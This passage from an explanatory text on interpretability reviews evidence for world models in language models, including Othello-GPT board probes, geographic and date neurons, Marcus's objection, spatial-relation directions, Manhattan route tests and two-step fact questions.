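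If a probe trained on ordinary answers fails this test, it may have learned familiarity because that was the easier signal in its training data. Training a second probe on equal numbers of examples from all four rows would show whether the activations contain a better signal. The researcher can also rewrite the model's answers as complete statements and apply a truth direction trained on plain and negated statements about other topics. If that direction labels the associated errors as true, it reads agreement with the model's memory.

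## Judging claims that a model contains a world model

Even if a truth probe reads only whether a statement agrees with the model's memory, that memory could be part of a *world model* rather than a list of separate facts. A world model is an internal representation whose structure mirrors the world's and which the model uses to produce its answers. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded from their maps that language models have the basic ingredients of a world model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a correlation with location is not a model.

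They disagree partly because "contains a world model" combines three claims that need different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Example for places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The property is decodable | A probe beats the floor on held-out entities | The probe locates new towns better than spelling or word associations do |
| The representation has the right structure | Distances, order or composition match the world, beyond what the probe's labels supplied | The probe puts the towns of a held-out country in the right order |
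| The model uses the structure | The model answers questions whose answers it hasn't stored, and an intervention changes related answers consistently | Moving Oslo south in the activations shortens its distance to Rome and lengthens its distance to Tromsø |

Researchers can test whether a model uses a world model because there are too many possible questions for it to have memorized all the answers. Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 world places form about 783 million pairs, and text can state the distance for only a small share of them. A model that gets most distances right must compute them from something more compact than a list of distances. Two coordinates per place would be enough, but a table of distances between countries would also give many good answers. The test therefore needs pairs for which the countries alone give a poor answer, such as two towns in Russia.

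### Othello-GPT

Board games are a cleaner test than geography because a model can't store their positions by name. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, an eight-layer GPT model, on lists of Othello moves. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each move flips the opponent's discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The model received each move as one token, such as "A4", and was never given the board or the rules.

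After training on 20 million random legal games, the model made an illegal top prediction only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the model had memorized games, Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of the game tree. A model trained on the remaining games had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games. Some of the removed games reach the same positions as games in the training data, but the model's input contains only moves, so it would still have to infer that the positions match.

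Legal moves alone can be weak evidence that a model represents the board. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) give the example of a Connect-4 variant with 1,000 rows, where a column is a legal move until it fills up. A model that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions. Legal moves are much harder to make by chance in Othello, where an untrained model's top prediction was illegal 93% of the time.

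Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each tile as black, white or empty. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of tiles. Probes with a hidden layer misclassified as few as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on an untrained network.

"Emergent World Representations" tested whether a model trained on Othello games uses the board state that a probe reads from its activations. The experiment changed the activations until the probe reported a different state for one tile. It repeated the change at each later layer, because otherwise the model partly restored the original board. For a new board with *N* legal moves, the error count was the number of wrong and missing moves in the model's top *N* predictions. The average was 0.12 errors with the intervention and 2.68 without it. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. The model can't have memorized the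 legal moves for those boards from its training games, so it must have computed them from the changed representation.

### Mine and yours instead of black and white

Linear probes did badly because they were looking for the wrong property. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that Othello-GPT represents each disc relative to the player whose turn it is. Let *m* be +1 for that player's own discs and −1 for the opponent's, and let *s* be +1 on black's turns and −1 on white's. If black is +1 and white −1, then

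color = *m* · *s*.

A linear probe on a model trained to play Othello can read whether a disc is "mine" or "yours", but it can't combine that with whose turn it is to work out the disc's color. When Nanda and colleagues trained linear probes on "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty", accuracy rose from at most 75% to 99.6%. Negated statements cause the same problem for truth probes.

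Garg's floor makes the difference clearer. A predictor that receives which player placed each disc, but never simulates the flips, is right about 80% of tiles. It identifies every empty tile and every disc that still has its original color. The linear color probe's accuracy of 0.74 is below this floor, so its share of the headroom is

(0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

The "mine/theirs" probe scores 0.99, which is 92% of the way from the floor of 0.81 to the ceiling. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board. The probe must therefore be reading the effect of the flips, which the model has to compute from the whole sequence of moves.

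Garg's nonlinear color probe recovered only 45% of the headroom. Li and colleagues' best nonlinear color probe was 98.3% accurate, which would be about 92% of the headroom by the same formula. Garg's lower figure therefore probably reflects weaker probes rather than missing information.

Nanda and colleagues also simplified the intervention. They added the probe's direction for "mine", "yours" or "empty" to the activation at each layer. These are the average numbers of wrong and missing moves:

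| Change to one tile | No intervention | Nonlinear probe | Adding a linear direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the disc | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove the disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A model can have a world model and also use shortcuts on the same task. From about the middle of the game, the Othello model's predictions of legal moves were often correct at an earlier layer than the first one where the probes could read the whole board, and this became more common towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that simpler rules may be enough when few tiles are empty. But changing the model's internal representation of the board after move 30 still changed its predicted moves, with an average of 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the intervention.

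Training data also matters. Li and colleagues trained a second model on championship games, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal moves. Vafa and colleagues found that this model usually failed to treat two openings as equivalent when they led to the same board. The model trained on random games did well on this test.

Later studies found similar board representations in other models. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello moves, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned very similar board features. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe works even on a one-layer model. Next-token training can therefore produce a representation that satisfies all three claims. These results don't show that a language model has such a representation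 of geography, because no rule gives a town's coordinates and the model has to memorize at least some of them.

### Place and date neurons

For geography, the evidence for decodability is good. Llama-2's activations contain more information about where places are than spelling or averaged word vectors can explain, at least for world and US places. The evidence for structure is mixed, since probes put held-out countries in roughly the right direction but not at the right position. As for use, RAVEL found a feature in Llama-2-7B that often changes the latitude the model gives for a city. That doesn't show that the model uses latitude for anything else, such as working out a distance.

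Gurnee and Tegmark looked in single neurons for evidence that Llama-2 uses the information their probes read. They searched for neurons whose input or output weights point in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found several that respond to an entity's location or time across different kinds of entities. These neurons are better evidence than the probe itself, because the model learned them without seeing coordinate labels. But a neuron can track location by responding to something correlated with it.

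The activation of one neuron in Llama-2-7B had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Gurnee and Tegmark gave the model prompts stating that a work "was written in 19" and fixed this neuron's activation at different values. This changed the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book, which is good evidence that the neuron can affect stated dates, although it comes from only three prompts.

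They also set individual neurons to zero while the model processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten predictions that worsened most. For one "space neuron", all ten concerned climate. Seven were codes for tropical climate types, two were temperatures, and one was the hottest month. For another, the next word was "Europe" in five cases and "Western" or "Southern" in two. Neurons that encode coordinates could have these effects, but so could one neuron that encodes climate and another that encodes being in Europe.

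The neuron that changed the decades mostly affected titles, and only two of the ten predictions listed for it were digits of a year. Perhaps, besides stating the date, the model uses it to choose among an artist's works. These lists contain only the most extreme cases, so they don't show how much the neurons matter on average.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, intervened on spatial representations in two smaller language models, DeBERTa and GPT-Neo. The interventions affected next-word prediction and performance on a task that requires geographic information. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models use an internal model of space. But a change in performance is weaker evidence than a specific change in the answers, because it could also come from damage to correlated information, such as which country a place is in.

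Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model represents a place as a combination of nearby reference points, at several scales. This representation would be partly a set of region features and partly a coordinate system, which would explain why tests designed to separate the two give mixed results.

### Marcus's objection and the reply

Marcus had little doubt about Gurnee and Tegmark's results but rejected their interpretation. He noted that older methods had already extracted rough maps from text, and that text naturally mentions Dallas and Austin together. He held that a world model has to support reliable answers to new questions. His colleague Ernest Davis proposed a test that he expected the language model to fail. The published map puts some North American cities in the Atlantic, so one could ask the language model for the distance from one of these cities to a city in the right place.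 An answer that doesn't reflect the misplaced position would be evidence that the language model doesn't use the map.

One reply is that a coordinate is structured knowledge even if the model simply looks it up. If all places share a latitude direction *w*, then

*w · h*(Oslo) − *w · h*(Rome)

gives their difference in latitude, and the same calculation works for any other pair, including pairs that no text mentions together. A table with a different format for every city would not allow this. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) goes further and takes the clear layout of the maps as a sign that the representations go beyond statistical associations. That inference is too quick, because word associations alone also produce maps.

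In the comments on jacob_drori's post about the globe, gwern points out that people can draw opposite conclusions from the success of simple word embeddings. Those who are sure that embeddings have no world model conclude that a similar result for a language model means little, while others can conclude that embeddings also capture some of the world's structure. The reply to Marcus is convincing as a claim about structure, but it doesn't meet his standard, which is that the model uses that structure.

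Davis also noted that the map treats longitude as a straight line from −180 to 180 degrees, although the two ends meet. This fault comes from the probe's labels, and jacob_drori avoided it by predicting positions on a globe.

In Davis's test, a misplaced city may be the probe's error and not the model's, so the researcher should train several probes on different samples of places and keep only the cities that all of them misplace in the same direction. An intervention avoids this problem. If the researcher moves Oslo 10 degrees south along the latitude direction, the model should put it about 1,100 km closer to Rome and about 1,100 km farther from Tromsø. If only its answer about Oslo's latitude changes, the direction affects that answer but not the model's geography. The test should include towns that rarely occur in the same text, because the model is less likely to have stored the distances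 between them.

### Positions stated in the text

A model can't have memorized the position of a cup that exists only in the prompt. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B short texts such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes identified the relations almost perfectly. Since the text states the relation, this shows little more than that the information is still present in later layers.

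The study's main evidence is how the directions for different spatial relations relate to one another. If the model represents space with coordinates, the direction for "below" should be the opposite of the one for "above", and the direction for "above and right" should be the sum of the directions for "above" and "right". In the full activations at layer 24, "left" and "right" were nearly opposite, with an angle of 15 degrees between one direction and the reverse of the other. This angle was 63 degrees for "above" and "below" and 84 degrees for "in front" and "behind", which means that "in front" and "behind" were almost unrelated. For two-dimensional combinations such as "above and right", the sum differed from the actual direction by 67 degrees on average.

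After Tehenan and colleagues reduced the activations to a few principal components, the errors for opposites fell to between 5 and 12 degrees, and the average error for these sums fell to 6 degrees. Some of this improvement could come from the method itself, because principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, and subtracting the average of any two vectors from each makes them exact opposites. The effect is weaker with six relations, but a control with six unrelated words would show how large it is.

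They also added the directions to the activations and asked the model where the object was. The answer matched the added direction in 74.3% of 600 cases. It always matched for "above", "below" and "left", but for "behind" it matched in only 5% of cases. The expected answer was the relation itself, so the intervention may just have made the model more likely to output a particular word. A better test of whether the model uses the directions would change the cup's position from above the table to below it and then ask what is above the cup. The model would have to derive "the table" from the new position.

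An intervention can also have different effects in different contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) found a direction that made a model more likely to answer yes in simple prompts. After a long conversation, it had the opposite effect on questions about chakras, but its effects on questions about consciousness were similar in both settings. Researchers should therefore repeat an intervention in several kinds of context before claiming that a model uses a representation in general.

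### Routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model's answers are consistent with a single map. They trained GPT-2-style models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters, on routes through Manhattan. Each example listed a starting point, a destination, and then directions such as "east" and "north". The city's 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets determine which turns are legal.

They used two main tests:

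- *Compression.* Two routes that reach the same intersection, with the same destination, should allow the same next moves. The model fails if it accepts a continuation after one route but not after the other.
- *Distinction.* Two different situations allow different sequences of moves. The model should accept a sequence only in the situation where it is legal.

The last column of the table shows the share of routes that stayed valid when, with 10% probability at each turn, the researchers replaced the model's choice with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

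| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe for current intersection | Compression | Distinction, recall | Valid with detours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Shortest paths with varied street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A linear probe could read the current intersection from every model with at least 91% accuracy, yet two of the models could hardly handle detours. A decodable position therefore doesn't guarantee a usable map. Vafa and colleagues also reconstructed a street map from the random-walk model's routes. It included streets in physically impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. Routes from the true map, with random errors added at the same rate, gave a much more accurate reconstruction.

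These tests are somewhat biased against the models trained on shortest paths. Those models learned to avoid legal but indirect turns, so they may reject such a turn even if they represent the street correctly. The random-walk model had no such training, so its compression score of 0.50 is stronger evidence of an incoherent map. But it handled this level of detours perfectly, so a model can have an inconsistent map that is still good enough for many tasks.

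Vafa and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in language models that solved seating puzzles with three people. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often accepted different further statements after one set than after the other, so its compression score was only 0.21.

### Two-step questions

One way to test whether a model combines stored facts is to ask which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model could recall 1984 and then the host of that year's Olympics, or it could answer "United States" because her name often occurs near those words. Yang, Kassner and colleagues found in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) that 85% of the questions in an earlier dataset were open to such shortcuts.

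One study tested 41 models on a new dataset of 7,232 questions that each require combining two facts. The dataset excludes every question whose starting entity occurred in the same document as the answer, based on a search of about 4.8 billion documents. It also excludes questions that a model could answer from part of the entity's name or without the name at all. The models had to answer directly, without writing out the intermediate step. Each model's score was the share of correct answers among the questions for which it knew both facts separately.

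The best models answered more than 80% of these questions correctly when the intermediate answer was a country, as in naming the national anthem of the country where a university is located. When it was a year, they answered only about 6% correctly. Larger models did only slightly better. Accuracy rose much more, and varied less across question types, when models wrote out the steps.

The result for countries is evidence that models can use one stored fact to retrieve another when the combination is unlikely to be in their training data. However, only 166 of the 7,232 questions involve a country, while 6,975 involve a year. Yang and colleagues also found that the intermediate answer appeared more often in the activations for the types of questions that models answered well. This fits the recall circuit, in which early layers add attributes like the country to the activation at a name, and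 later layers can then look up the anthem. Birth years may become available too late for a second lookup.

A probe might read a person's birth year from the activations even if the model can't use that year to work out which Olympics were held then. Stating a value and using it in a further step therefore need separate tests.

### When stored facts form a map

A model that memorizes facts one at a time may still end up with a map. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compare two ways to store which entities are neighbors. If *e*(*u*) and *e*(*v*) are the vectors for two entities, the model's score for *v* as a neighbor of *u* could be

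*e*(*u*) · *W e*(*v*), with arbitrary vectors and a matrix *W* that lists the neighbors, or

*e*(*u*) · *e*(*v*), with vectors that place neighbors close together.

The vectors contain information about the network as a whole only in the version without *W*. In that version, they reflect which entities are several steps apart, even though the training data included only single steps.

Researchers trained models on a network of paths that all start from one central point. The training data included every link and, for 75% of the paths, also gave the first point after the center. The models then had to name that first point for the remaining paths, given only each path's end. A model that stored each link separately would have to trace back up to ten links without feedback on the intermediate steps, which is very hard to learn. Yet the models reached as much as 100% accuracy on networks of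 up to 50,000 points. Points on the same path had similar vectors, so a model could find the first point with a single comparison. The models failed when the researchers kept these vectors fixed at random values.

The map formed even when training included only single links. After further training on the path question, the model was highly accurate on new paths. A model can thus learn the right structure before using it, so failing a test that requires using the structure doesn't prove that the structure is missing.

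Noroozizadeh and colleagues caution that their evidence for models building a map from local links so far comes only from symbolic tasks, and that results in natural language are mixed. The finding may therefore not apply to geography, even though text contains many local facts, such as which towns are near each other. Even in their small experiments, they can't fully explain why the model forms a map instead of storing a list of links. The list can be learned in about two training steps, while the map takes about 100, and limits on the model's size don't force it to form a map. A map also retrieves facts only approximately and may suggest links that don't exist.

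### Small and older models

The successes on small models apply only partly to current ones. Othello-GPT has eight layers and activations of 512 numbers, so a model evidently doesn't need to be large to represent the board. But every training example for Othello-GPT depended on the board, while very little of a language model's training text depends on exact coordinates. A current model could represent latitude very well or still rely mostly on regions, and only tests on that model can show which.

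The failures carry over less well to current models, which are much stronger and usually reason in writing before they answer. Llama-2 dates from 2023, and the models in the tests of routes, puzzles and two-step questions date from 2024 or earlier. Even in 2024, written reasoning greatly improved two-step answers. It also makes it harder to test whether a model uses the structure of its activations. A model that writes down the coordinates of two towns and applies a distance formula gives the right answer, but it may not have used that structure to compare them. To study the structure, a researcher should require an immediate answer and test written reasoning separately.
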